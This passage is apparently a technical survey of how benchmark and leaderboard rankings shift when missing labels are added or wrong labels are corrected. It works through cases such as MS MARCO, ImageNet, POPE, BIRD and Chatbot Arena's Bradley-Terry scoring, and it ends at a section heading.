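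The classifier relies on undiscovered relevant documents resembling the discovered ones. If most of the relevant documents in the pool contain the title words, it may treat those words as a sign of relevance and reject relevant documents that the pool missed. The Sabir run gives some idea of the difficulty. Its queries, which were also trained on earlier judgments for the same topics, reached a MAP of 0.90 on the training documents and 0.27 on the new ones. That is a harder test than filling gaps within one collection, because the new documents came from a different archive and other assessors judged them. The classifier's errors can favour some systems over others, because a search engine that ranks documents by the same features as the classifier will have more of its unjudged documents counted as relevant.

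## What happened to rankings when sparse benchmarks received more labels, 2021 to 2024

TREC's assessors labelled a couple of thousand documents for each of about 50 topics. When machine-learning researchers began building their own search and question-answering benchmarks in the mid-2010s, they instead collected thousands of questions, labelled one or a few correct answers for each, and counted everything else as wrong. Between 2021 and 2024, several groups added labels to such benchmarks, or built more completely labelled ones, to find out whether the rankings would stay the same.

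### One labelled passage among 8.8 million

MS MARCO, the best-known of these benchmarks, began as a test of reading comprehension. *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues, 2021) describes how it was labelled. Its makers took questions from Bing's search logs, retrieved documents with Bing, and used a program to extract ten candidate passages. An assessor looked at the ten together and marked one, or occasionally several, that contained an answer. The assessor did not have to find every passage with an answer, or the best one. Of the 6,980 questions in the public development set, 94% have a single labelled passage, and none has more than four.

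Reading comprehension needs only one labeled passage with the answer per question. Researchers then used the same labels to rank search systems, where a missing label lowers a system's score. They accepted the missing labels because labeling so few passages per question let them cover far more questions, including over 500,000 for training. TREC-style pooling often takes dozens of judgments per question, even when it pools only the top three results from each system.

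The leaderboard uses *mean reciprocal rank* (MRR). A system scores 1 on a question if the labelled passage comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and 0 if it is not in the first ten. Mackenzie, Petri and Moffat (2021), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of the MSMARCO Passage Collection*, show how this score can mislead, using the question "how long is super bowl game". A standard word-matching system returned three passages that all give the answer as about four hours. Only the third has a label, so the system scored 1/3. Another system could score 1 by returning the same passages with the labelled one first.

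Many researchers expected such accidents to even out. *Mr. TyDi* (2021), which introduced a multilingual benchmark with about one labelled answer per question, predicted that fuller labels would change the scores but probably not the findings. It cited the TREC Deep Learning Track, where assessors judged pooled results for a small number of MS MARCO questions and the findings were largely consistent with those from the sparse labels. The organisers of MS MARCO say in *MS MARCO* (2021), a paper defending the benchmark, that they used both labelling schemes in both evaluations as a check. However, Arabzadeh and colleagues reported that the leaderboard's top system ranked lower under TREC's fuller labels.

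### New preferred answers for MS MARCO

Arabzadeh and colleagues had noticed that their own system's top results often looked better than the labelled passages. To test this, they paid crowd workers to compare the labelled passages side by side with the top results of a system that had by then fallen to 30th on the leaderboard. The system put an unlabelled passage first for 5,112 of the 6,980 questions, and the workers preferred that passage to the labelled one in 58.6% of these cases. A system that always put the labelled passage first would have a perfect MRR of 1, yet people would more often prefer the results of the 30th-ranked system.

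They then made new labels for 500 questions. For each question, they pooled the top passage from each of 11 systems, added the originally labelled passage, and had workers compare every pair once. The passage with the most wins became the new correct answer. For 46 questions, three passages tied for the most wins, each having beaten one of the other two, and all three counted as correct.

The old and new rankings of the 16 available systems had a τ of 0.65, so 21 of the 120 pairs of systems changed order. Of those 21 pairs, 19 were among the ten strongest systems, which form only 45 pairs. Within that group, τ was about 0.16, little better than chance.

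| System | MRR, original labels | Rank | MRR, new labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.401 | 1 | 0.507 | 7 |
| B | 0.395 | 2 | 0.564 | 3 |
| C | 0.388 | 3 | 0.583 | 1 |
| D | 0.386 | 4 | 0.504 | 8 |
| E | 0.372 | 5 | 0.496 | 10 |
| F | 0.370 | 6 | 0.570 | 2 |
| G | 0.366 | 7 | 0.520 | 6 |
| H | 0.361 | 8 | 0.562 | 4 |
| I | 0.354 | 9 | 0.546 | 5 |
| J | 0.344 | 10 | 0.499 | 9 |

Some movement was likely because only 0.057 separated first from tenth place on the original labels. But system C went from trailing A by 0.013 to leading it by 0.076. C's developers had, unusually, trained it to compare passages with one another instead of classifying each as relevant or not. Arabzadeh and colleagues worried that the leaderboard had hidden a promising method.

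The new labels also have weaknesses. Only one worker judged each pair, and the workers made mistakes. When the system and the original label agreed on the best passage, workers still chose the system's second result a third of the time. The winner also depends on how the analyst uses the judgments. If systems are compared directly by how often workers preferred their top passages, H beats every other system, including C.

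The experiment also replaced the original labels and changed what counted as correct. Workers chose the passage that *best* answered the question, while the original assessors had marked one that contained an answer. The reversals therefore reflect both this change and the larger number of passages judged.

Mackenzie and colleagues kept the original labels and added more, and the rankings changed much less. They used each labelled passage as a search query, took the passages most similar to it, and treated up to 20 of them per question as correct. The scores of 75 systems rose considerably, but their order changed little. A version of τ that gives more weight to the top of the ranking stayed above 0.9 on all three measures they tried.

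Humans checked only 60 of these extra labels, and 19 of those were the original labelled passage. There is also reason to expect stable rankings from this method, because a system that ranks the labelled passage highly will tend to rank similar passages highly too. Adding them therefore mostly rewards the systems that were already ahead. Relevant passages that differ from the labelled one, like those the Sabir run found for AQUAINT, would be a harder test.

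### Added facts in a knowledge graph

A *knowledge graph* is a database of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Shia LaBeouf, profession, actor). Models that complete such graphs receive a fact with the subject or object removed and rank all possible entries for the gap. Test sets contain only facts already in the database, which is incomplete. In one widely used set, FB15k-237, the only recorded answer for the languages spoken by European Americans was American English. A model that ranked Spanish highly therefore got no more credit than one that ranked Mandarin Chinese highly.

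In *Re-thinking Knowledge Graph Completion Evaluation from an Information Retrieval Perspective*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022) applied pooling to this problem. They drew a random 5% of the test set, or 1,023 facts, and collected the top ten predictions of six models for each gap. They rejected obviously false candidates automatically and gave 12,599 others to graduate students, who looked them up in sources such as Wikipedia. Two students judged each candidate and a third settled disagreements. The sample grew to 22,492 judged statements, of which 2,738 were true, including 1,715 added by pooling.

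The group then ranked 13 models on the sample before and after the additions. Under the usual form of MRR, τ between the two rankings was 0.359 after adding the 287 correct answers found among the pooled models' top two predictions, and −0.23 after adding those found among their top ten, the full depth of the pools. With the full pools, 48 of the 78 pairs of models switched order, more than expected if the second ranking had been random. Compared with the ranking on the full original test set, one model fell from first to eighth, another fell from fourth to last, and a third rose from twelfth to fourth.

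The averaging method explains part of this. The usual form of MRR, called *micro* MRR, gives each correct answer equal weight. A question with nine known answers counts nine times, so adding answers to a question increases its weight in the average. *Macro* MRR counts each question once, using the highest-ranked correct answer.

Suppose a test has two questions with one known answer each. Model X ranks the answer to question 1 first and the answer to question 2 fourth, while model Y ranks them fourth and second. X scores 0.625 and Y scores 0.375 under both methods. Annotators then find eight more correct answers to question 2, which each model had ranked directly below the known one. Micro MRR leaves out the other correct answers when it computes the rank of each one, so all nine count as fourth for X and second for Y.

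| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Before, micro and macro | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| After, micro | (1 + 9 · 0.25)/10 = 0.325 | (0.25 + 9 · 0.5)/10 = 0.475 |
| After, macro | (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625 | (0.25 + 0.5)/2 = 0.375 |

Y overtakes X under micro MRR, although neither model has become better or worse at either question. Macro scores change only when a new correct answer ranks above the best one already known. Zhou and colleagues found macro rankings more stable than micro rankings at every pool depth, but still not very stable. With the full pools, τ was only about 0.18 for macro MRR, which was 0.41 higher than for micro MRR. They recommend reporting both macro and micro scores, since macro averages may give too much influence to relations with a single correct answer.

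It is hard to say how much of the change came from the added labels, because drawing the sample had already changed the ranking. τ between the rankings on the full test set and the 5% sample was 0.79, or 8 reversed pairs. The falls from first to eighth and from fourth to last include this effect, because they compare the full test set with the pooled sample. The τ of −0.23 excludes it, since both rankings use the same sample with different labels.

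Even that comparison changes more than the labels, since each added fact also becomes a new test item. If annotators add Boston to the places contained in the United States, the models are now also tested on which place contains Boston. This question has one correct answer, and no label for it was missing before. Added labels should hardly matter for questions of this type, but when Zhou and colleagues looked at them separately, τ for micro MRR was only 0.03 in one of the two groups and 0.56 in the other. They attribute this to the larger number of questions. The mix of relations had also shifted, but restoring the original mix raised the overall τ only from −0.23 to −0.21.

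The study therefore shows that extending a test set by pooling can overturn a ranking, but not how much of the change came from correcting wrong verdicts. Measuring that would require keeping the questions and their weights fixed and adding only the missing answers. The pools may also favour some models, because only six of the 13 contributed to them.

### D-MERIT and the choice of the single label

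Rassin and colleagues avoided the problem of changing questions by removing labels instead of adding them. They started with D-MERIT, their search dataset with nearly complete labels. Its queries come from Wikipedia's list pages and ask for members of a group, such as the National Wildlife Refuges in West Virginia. A passage is relevant if it shows that something belongs to the group. The researchers gathered the introductions of articles that link to a member's own article, and had the language model GPT-4 judge about 250,000 of them. The dataset has 1,196 queries and 60,333 relevant passages, with a mean of 50 per query and a median of 22.

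In their experiment with one label per query, they scored the 12 search systems by recall in the first 20 results. Besides random and system-chosen labels, they tried three other ways of choosing the passage. The table compares each resulting ranking with the ranking based on all the labels.

| Passage kept for each query | τ | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.936 | 3.2% |
| From the article with the most incoming links | 0.696 | 15.1% |
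| Shortest | 0.696 | 15.1% |
| Longest | 0.545 | 22.8% |
| First one returned by a search system | 0.616 | 19.2% |

The last row is an average over the 12 systems, each of which was used in turn to choose the labels and was left out of the resulting ranking. The position of QLD, which scores passages by the words they share with the query, depended on which system was used. QLD came first when the labels were chosen using BM25, another word-matching system, and last when they were chosen using any of four systems based on neural networks. Systems of the same type tend to find the same passages, so a label chosen using one of them favours the others.

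Random selection works well here, but it is rarely practical. Rassin and colleagues estimate that a question in TREC's 2020 track had roughly 500 relevant passages among more than 8 million. An annotator who drew passages at random would have to read about 16,000 to find a relevant one. Annotators generally read what a search engine returns instead, as the MS MARCO assessors did.

The number of labels needed also depends on how close the systems are. Rassin and colleagues added labels step by step, starting with the ones the search systems had chosen. For pairs that differed very significantly on the full labels (p below 0.01), labelling about 20% of the relevant passages reduced reversals to about 10%. For pairs without a significant difference, almost all the relevant passages needed labels. With only one system-chosen label per query, half of these close pairs were in the wrong order,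 which is no better than chance. However, even the full labels do not show which system in such a pair is better, so the "correct" order is uncertain.

GPT-4 made the reference labels, so "correct" here means agreement with GPT-4. Human raters accepted its labels for 84.7% of 1,300 passages, but they saw each label before judging it, which probably made them more lenient. Of the labels they rejected, 141 were "relevant" and 57 were "not relevant", so the dataset probably contains too many passages labeled relevant. It seems to be missing few relevant passages. When the researchers pooled the top 20 results of all 12 systems for 23 queries, raters found 35 relevant passages that the dataset lacked, compared with 990 that it already had.

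Unlike most MS MARCO questions, D-MERIT's queries ask for a whole group and have many answers by design. In *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits*, Yan, Craswell and colleagues (2022) tested single labels on 50 questions held out from MS MARCO, with 63 systems from TREC's 2021 track. They compared MRR on one label per question with the official TREC score, NDCG@10, which adds up the relevance grades of the first ten results, with less weight for lower ranks, and divides by the best possible total.

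Yan and colleagues drew each question's label at random from its highest-graded passages and repeated this 1,000 times. In 95% of the draws, τ was between 0.485 and 0.735. The original MS MARCO labels gave 0.51, near the bottom of this range. Using the passages crowd workers had picked as the best answers gave a value near the top. The system that came first on the MS MARCO labels was just below the median on a measure based on the workers' preferences. Its developers knew MS MARCO well, and Yan and colleagues suggest that this expertise may have hurt the system on other labels.

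These values for random labels are far below D-MERIT's 0.936. One likely reason is that 50 questions with one label each leave a lot of noise, which averages out over more than a thousand queries. Another is that Yan and colleagues compared two different measures, which would not rank the systems identically even with complete labels. Random selection removes the bias towards certain systems, but a benchmark still needs enough labelled questions to rank them reliably. If a search engine chose a leaderboard's labels, the bias remains even with thousands of questions labelled in the same way.

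### Tests from 2026

In *Completing Missing Annotation*, Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied MS MARCO and six other question sets with one or a few labels per question. They had two copies of a language model debate whether each candidate passage was relevant, and sent the case to a human if the copies still disagreed after two rounds. This added 29,824 relevant passages to the existing 6,976. On 700 passages that experts had also judged, the debate's verdicts had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on relevant and on irrelevant passages) of 95.2%. Ban and colleagues rescored 25 search systems and report that the missing labels had distorted their ranking. Like the 2021 MS MARCO study, this supports the claim that sparse labels can mislead, but it does not show whether the distortion came from the number of labels or from the way the original assessors chose them.

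Nelson and colleagues tested selection more directly. They divided their 11 search systems into six families and ran the "leave out uniques" test on each family in turn. This reversed the order of 8 pairs of systems on a dataset of financial questions, 10 on one about COVID-19, 1 on a set of financial reports, and none on Natural Questions, a set of Google queries. No system's score fell by more than 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1. They attribute the lack of reversals on Natural Questions to the large overlap in the documents the families found, which left few found by only one family.

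Two other benchmarks from 2026 had label gaps of very different sizes. *mamabench and mamaretrieval* (2026), a benchmark for medical search in maternal and newborn health, widened its pool for 100 queries and found that the original held only about half of the known relevant passages. It rebuilt the pool with the top 20 results from six different kinds of search system. *ProSearch* (2026), a benchmark for finding laboratory protocols, reports a similar check on 300 queries using the top ten results of 19 systems, in which only 1.86% of the newly judged passages were relevant. In a separate test, removing the correct answers recovered from a pool of near misses left its conclusions about the systems largely unchanged.

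## Rankings after benchmark labels were corrected, 2020 to 2026

The studies of sparse benchmarks mostly dealt with correct answers that had no label. In many other benchmarks, every item has a label, but some labels are wrong. Correcting these labels, called relabelling, can lower a model's score as well as raise it.

A model gains the items where its answer matches only the new label, and loses those where its answer matched only the old one. Let e be the share of labels that change. On those items, let n be the share of the model's answers that match the new label and o the share that match the old one. Then

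change in score = e · (n − o)

Suppose 10% of a benchmark's labels are wrong. If every model is right on 60% of those items and matches the wrong label on 10%, correcting the labels raises every score by 5 points and leaves the ranking unchanged. But if model A is right on 30% and matches the wrong label on 50%, while model B is right on 70% and matches the wrong label on 10%, the correction lowers A's score by 2 points and raises B's by 6. B then overtakes A if A's lead was less than 8 points.

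Such differences can arise if a model has learned the errors, for example from training data with the same kinds of mistakes. They can also arise if the wrong labels are concentrated on one kind of item and so lower the scores of models that tend to answer in a certain way. The number of changed labels limits how far the gap between two models can move, to at most 2e, or 20 points in this example.

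### Mislabelled images in ImageNet

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for label errors in ten widely used test sets. In the ImageNet validation set, which has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes, they used a trained classifier to find 5,440 images whose labels looked doubtful. They showed each image to five crowd workers, with its label and the classifier's preferred alternative. For 2,916 images, fewer than three workers accepted the original label. The researchers relabelled 1,428 of these, where a majority chose the alternative, and removed the other 1,488, where the workers saw both classes, saw neither, or did not reach a majority.

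The ranking of 34 existing models was essentially the same on the original and corrected ImageNet sets. The same was true of 13 models on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Relabelled images made up only 2.9% of the corrected ImageNet set, so relabelling could not have changed the gap between any two models by more than about 6 percentage points.

On the 1,428 relabelled images alone, the order was very different. NASNet, a large model, came first of 34 when scored with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small model, went from last to first.

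Northcutt and colleagues tested how many wrong labels it would take to change the overall ranking by randomly removing correctly labelled images, so that the relabelled ones made up a growing share of the set. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 when that share reached about 9%. At that point, ResNet-50's lead on the correctly labelled images (91% of the set) offsets its deficit on the relabelled ones (9%), so the deficit is about ten times the lead.

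Northcutt and colleagues offer two possible explanations without settling which is right. Large models may be better at learning systematic labelling errors from the training data. Researchers may also have chosen newer designs because they scored well on the faulty labels.

Another possible explanation is how the errors were found. A ResNet-50 flagged the ImageNet images, and an image counted as correctable only if workers confirmed the model's alternative label. The corrected labels are therefore ones that a ResNet-50 proposed, which probably helps similar models such as ResNet-18. Pooling similarly favors the systems that choose the documents for judging. The CIFAR-10 evidence is weaker still, because workers agreed on a correction for only 18 images, too few to rank 13 models.

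The 2.9% is also too low. Experts checked a sample of images that the classifier had not flagged and found 16% of them mislabelled. Most of these showed several classes or none of the suggested ones, and 3.2% of the sample had a single clear correction. Extending that rate to the whole set would raise the share of correctable images to perhaps 6 or 7%, still below the 9% at which ResNet-18 moves ahead.

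### A benchmark that collects wrong labels

Some benchmarks contain far more than 9% wrong labels because of how their makers chose the items. A common way to make a harder benchmark from a test set on which models already do well is to keep only the items they get wrong. This also selects mislabelled items, because a correct answer is marked as an error when the label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured the effect using ReImageNet, a newer and more thorough relabelling of ImageNet. According to ReImageNet, 11.1% of labels were wrong overall, compared with 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong.

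ImageNet-Hard, a published benchmark of this type, consists of 10,980 images that the model CLIP could not classify correctly in any of 324 zoomed crops. About half come from ImageNet, and for 32% of those that Guo could check, none of the benchmark's accepted answers is correct.

Guo rescored 103 models on this half in two ways. Lenient scoring accepts the original label and any class that ReImageNet's annotators found in the image. The best model's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. This method only adds accepted answers, so no score can fall, and a model that repeats a wrong label still gets credit. Strict scoring accepts only the classes the annotators found and leaves out images that show none of ImageNet's classes. On the remaining 4,767 images, the same model's score went from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change that could be due to chance.

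The model's score changed little under strict scoring because its gains and losses nearly cancelled out. It gained credit on 26% of the images it had originally got wrong and lost credit on 13% of those it had got right, so its credit changed on about 18% of all images.

The ranking changed little. Under strict scoring, τ was 0.93, so about 180 of the 5,253 model pairs changed order. Models in the top ten moved by up to two places. On a separate sample of 598 images from the whole benchmark, where two model graders supplied the additional answers, τ was 0.90.

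ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 with 9% of the labels wrong, so correcting a third of the labels could plausibly have changed the rankings more than it did. One likely reason the results differ is that ReImageNet's annotators drew a box around every noticeable object in each image, instead of accepting or rejecting one classifier's suggestion. Another likely reason is that the 103 models range from ordinary ImageNet classifiers to models pretrained on billions of images, so many pairs may be too far apart in accuracy for corrections to reverse their order.

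### Errors that penalise cautious models

POPE tests whether models that process both images and text report objects that are not there. Models answer questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" about 500 photographs. The correct answers are split equally between "yes" and "no" and come from MSCOCO, an older dataset whose annotators had marked the objects in each photograph. The three versions of the test use the same "yes" questions but different methods of choosing the absent objects.

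For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people check all the labels. Of the "yes" labels, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. For example, the original annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli. Only 1.7% of the "no" labels were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and scored 17 models on both the original and corrected sets.

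The benchmark's main score is F1, which combines two kinds of error:

F1 = 2 · TP / (2 · TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of objects a model correctly reports, FP is the number it reports that are absent, and FN is the number it misses. The table shows averages over the three versions.

| Model | F1 and rank, original | F1 and rank, corrected | Missed objects | Falsely reported objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
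| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1% (1) | 91.3% (10) | 98 → 12 | 217 → 215 |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9% (3) | 94.2% (1) | 206 → 56 | 86 → 84 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 89.3% (7) | 89.8% (16) | 132 → 47 | 197 → 213 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7% (12) | 94.1% (2) | 254 → 78 | 64 → 60 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4% (14) | 92.9% (4) | 305 → 117 | 40 → 44 |

InternVL2.5-78B answers "yes" less often than InternVL2.5-26B. Most of the 254 objects it appeared to miss under the original labels were absent or open to dispute. The wrong "yes" labels had lowered the scores of models that answer "yes" less often and raised the scores of those that answer "yes" too readily. Across all 17 models, 66 of the 136 pairs changed order, so τ is 0.03, about what two unrelated rankings would give.

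The rankings by precision (the share of reported objects that are present) and by recall (the share of present objects that are reported) stayed roughly the same. Only the ranking by F1, which combines the two, changed, because the wrong labels had given missed objects too much weight.

The rankings changed for reasons besides relabelling. Neuhaus and Hein removed more "yes" questions than they corrected, leaving about 1,180 of the original 1,500. With fewer present objects to find, false positives now weigh more heavily in F1. The models were also separated by only 4.4 points from first to last place on the original labels.

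### Corrected database queries

A text-to-SQL agent translates a question into a query in the database language SQL. BIRD, a popular benchmark for such agents, compares the result of each agent's query with that of a reference query written by a person. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and colleagues (2026) found errors in 263 of 498 items in an official subset of BIRD. For instance, one question was about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query also counted kindergarten pupils.

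They then drew 100 items at random from BIRD's public development set, corrected 48 of them and ran all 16 open-source leaderboard agents that they could reproduce. Twelve agents scored higher after the corrections and four scored lower, with relative changes from −7% to +31%. On average, an agent gained credit on 16.4 items and lost it on 8.0.

| Agent | Rank before | Rank after | Relative change in score |
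|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 | fell |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 | fell |
| GSR | 4 | 13 | +3% |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) | +26.6% |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) | +30.6% |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 | +29.3% |

Jin and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which uses the distance that each agent moves:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is an agent's change in rank and n is the number of agents. Like τ, it runs from −1 to 1, but the two scales are not interchangeable. Between the original and corrected items, ρ was only 0.32. The ranking on the same 100 items with their original labels agreed much better with the ranking on the full development set, at 0.85, so an unrepresentative sample is unlikely to explain the low figure.

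CHESS rose from 62% to 81% mainly because the reference queries had been wrong. In 12 cases it gained credit after only the reference query was corrected, and in 11 of them its original query matched the new reference. In five of the 12, the annotators had left out the keyword DISTINCT when counting, so their queries counted some entries more than once.

SFT CodeS-15B fell from 56% to 52%. In two cases it lost credit because it had also left out DISTINCT. An agent could learn this mistake from training examples that contain it, but two cases are too few to establish that. Most of its other losses came on items where both the question and the reference query had changed.

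The experiment changed more than the labels, because Jin and colleagues rewrote 19 of the questions and 17 of the accompanying hints in those items, along with 41 reference queries. An agent may produce a different query for a reworded question, so its score can change for reasons unrelated to the old label. When they corrected only the reference queries, the ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking on the fully corrected items. It is therefore uncertain how much of the drop to 0.32 comes from relabelling alone.

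The original order was also fragile, since only 6 points separated GenaSQL in sixth place from MAC-SQL in 14th. If two agents differ on 20 of 100 items, the standard error of the gap between them is about 4.5 points, so chance could explain many of these positions. Chance is less likely to explain why CHESS gained 19 points while the former leader lost points. There is good evidence that the corrections favoured some agents over others, but weaker evidence for any particular new rank.

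Taken together, the studies show that the share of wrong labels says little about how far a ranking will move.

| Benchmark | Models | Items affected | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 34 | 2.9% relabelled | essentially unchanged |
| ImageNet-Hard, ImageNet half | 103 | 32% without a correct accepted answer | τ = 0.93 |
| POPE | 17 | 5.5% wrong, 9% ambiguous | τ = 0.03, ρ = 0.00 |
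| BIRD sample | 16 | 48% corrected | ρ = 0.32 |

POPE had a much smaller share of wrong labels than ImageNet-Hard, but its wrong labels favoured one style of answering, and the models' scores were close enough for this to determine their order. An analyst can check whether label errors are likely to affect a leaderboard's ranking by relabelling a random sample of items and comparing n − o across models. If it is about the same for all of them, correcting the remaining labels will probably not change the order.

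### When experts disagree about the correct label

All these studies treat the new labels as better than the old ones, but in medicine two carefully made sets of labels can differ because they measure different things. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of labelling 650 chest X-rays. Two consultant radiologists labelled each image without seeing the patient's history, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. The same two radiologists separately labelled the written reports for those X-rays, whose writers had known the clinical background.

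The team ranked classifiers by how well their scores separated patients with a finding from patients without it. For consolidation (fluid or other material filling the lung's air spaces), the top model on the image labels ranked 13th on the report labels. For atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), the top model on the report labels ranked ninth on the image labels. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), the two rankings were nearly identical (ρ ≈ 0.96).

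Consolidation is hard to identify without the patient's history. Of the 148 cases that one radiologist labelled positive from the reports, 93 were not positive on the image labels. The two radiologists agreed almost perfectly about what the reports said, so the difference was not due to carelessness. Fytas and colleagues therefore treat neither set of labels as a correction of the other. The image labels are suited to testing what a model can detect in an X-ray, and the report labels to testing whether its output matches the conclusion that a doctor with the full history would reach.

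The overall correlation for consolidation was 0.88 to 0.89, even though the leading model fell twelve places. A correlation over many models can stay high even when the top ranks change a lot, so someone choosing a single model should check the top ranks separately.

The rankings were less stable among models the team had fine-tuned on local data. These included some of the strongest models, and for atelectasis their two rankings had a correlation of only about 0.21. Fytas and colleagues suggest that scores within this group were so close that small changes in the labels reordered the models.

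### Added tests for code

Coding benchmarks often use test cases instead of an answer key. A program counts as correct if it passes all the tests, so weak tests give credit to faulty programs. HumanEval+ adds tests to the problems in HumanEval. Adding tests can lower a score but not raise it, if the old tests stay and the new ones are correct.

New tests change the order if they reject enough of the leader's solutions. Suppose model A passes 80% of the problems and model B passes 78%. If the new tests reject a tenth of A's accepted solutions and a twentieth of B's, A falls to 72% and B to about 74%. If they reject the same share for both, the order cannot change.

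Similarly, Jin and colleagues added records to the databases for six items in their BIRD sample. One item was to find the driver with the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The original reference query sorted lap times as text, but on the existing data it gave the same result as a correct query. The researchers added a fictitious lap of just over 11 minutes. Sorting as text treats this time as shorter than one such as 1:45, so a query with the error now returns the wrong driver.

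Rankings with and without these database changes had a correlation of 0.95, so the extra records had little effect. However, they concerned only six of 100 items, and we cannot infer from this result how rankings would change if every problem in a coding benchmark received many more tests.

Labels generated by a program can also be wrong for reasons that more tests would not fix. *BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models understand how a program's running time and memory use grow with input size. The labels come from running programs on inputs of increasing size and fitting curves to the measurements. When people checked 125 labels of each kind, 84% of the running-time labels and 82% of the memory labels were correct. By the limit given earlier, errors in 16% of the labels could shift the gap between two models by up to 32 points, but only if one model matched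 every wrong label and the other gave the correct answer in each of those cases.

### Rankings that mix label versions

Corrections cause a further problem when a leaderboard keeps its old scores and evaluates only new entries on the corrected labels. On POPE's original labels, PaliGemma-3B came last of 17 models with an F1 of 85.7%, and InternVL2.5-26B came first with 90.1%. PaliGemma-3B scored 90.7% on the corrected labels, so it would have entered the leaderboard in first place if it had been submitted after the correction and the other models had not been rescored. With all the models scored on the corrected labels, it ranks 14th.

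Added test cases create the opposite bias by making a benchmark harder, so a new model can look worse than older models that weren't scored on the new tests. In either case, the ranking may be correct among the old entries and among the new ones, but wrong between an old entry and a new one.

Researchers can tell whether a benchmark's old ranking was stable only if the same models have been scored on both the original and corrected versions. If a new model leads the corrected version, its lead may come from the corrected labels, its own ability, or both.

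To prevent such mix-ups, a leaderboard should record which version of the labels produced each score. An audit by Jin and colleagues shows why this helps. Besides BIRD, they checked Spider 2.0-Snow, another text-to-SQL benchmark, and found errors in 76 of the 121 items with public reference queries (62.8%). The benchmark's owners updated the reference queries on 29 October 2025. Jin and colleagues state that they used the 20 August version and link to that exact copy, so readers can tell that the error rate does not describe the updated queries.

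The BIRD subset has two corrected versions, released under different names. One changes only the reference queries, and the other also resolves ambiguities in the questions. Anyone who has saved an agent's old queries can rescore them with the first version, but the second requires running the agent again because some of the questions are different.

The best model on the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard scored 70.5% under lenient scoring and 65.3% under strict scoring, although the corrections came from the same relabelling. The two percentages cover different sets of images. A useful record therefore includes the label version, the scoring rule and a list of excluded items.

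Each item also needs a permanent identifier. Northcutt and colleagues found that three of their ten datasets had no common numbering, which made it hard to match a model's saved outputs to the corrected labels, so they published index files. Fytas and colleagues had a harder problem with MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays. Experts had labelled some reports from an earlier release, but the text of those reports did not always match the current release. It was often unclear which current report an old label belonged to, so the team had the reports labelled again.

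## Preference leaderboards whose votes keep arriving, 2023 to 2026

Many requests to a chatbot, such as one for a poem or for advice, have no correct answer, so the replies can't be scored against an answer key. Some leaderboards instead ask people which of two replies they prefer. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them or for a tie. The operator, now called LMArena, turns the votes into a ranking and updates it as more arrive.

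In preference leaderboards, a label is a vote on a pair of outputs, and nearly all the possible labels are missing. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) analysed a published set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models, an average of about 29 votes for each of the 2,016 possible pairs. A visitor compares two models on a prompt, and the other 62 usually never answer it. The ranking therefore depends on a formula that infers how two models compare from votes that mostly involve other models.

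### The Bradley-Terry model

Most such leaderboards use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each model i has a score s_i, and the probability that a voter prefers its reply to model j's is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_j − s_i))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, and a model that leads by 1 has a 73% chance. A program looks for the scores that make the observed votes most likely. Only differences between scores matter, so the analyst fixes one model's score and measures the others relative to it.

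Suppose A has won 6 of 10 votes against C, B has won 7 of 10 against D, and C and D have each won 5 of their 10 votes against each other. No other pair has been compared. If D's score is fixed at 0, C's is also 0, A's is ln(6/4) = 0.41, and B's is ln(7/3) = 0.85. Then C wins three more votes against D.

| | A | B | C | Ahead of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new votes | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0 | B |
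| After C's first new win | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.18 | B |
| After C's third new win | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.47 | A |

A overtakes B even though neither took part in a new vote. A has faced only C, so A's score depends on C's.

On a real leaderboard many routes connect each pair of models, so one vote usually moves the scores much less. For a new vote that i wins against j, the approximation that Oyarhoseini and colleagues use comes to

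Δs = (1 − P) · H⁻¹ · (e_i − e_j)

Δs lists the changes in all the scores. P is the probability of this result under the existing scores, and e_i − e_j is a list with 1 for model i, −1 for model j and 0 for the rest. The matrix H describes how much information the existing votes carry about each pair, and its inverse spreads the effect to models that weren't in the vote. In the example, the formula estimates the effect of C's first new win as 0.20 for both C and A, close to the exact 0.18. Because of the factor 1 − P, an upset changes the scores more than an expected result does.

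### How many comparisons a ranking needs

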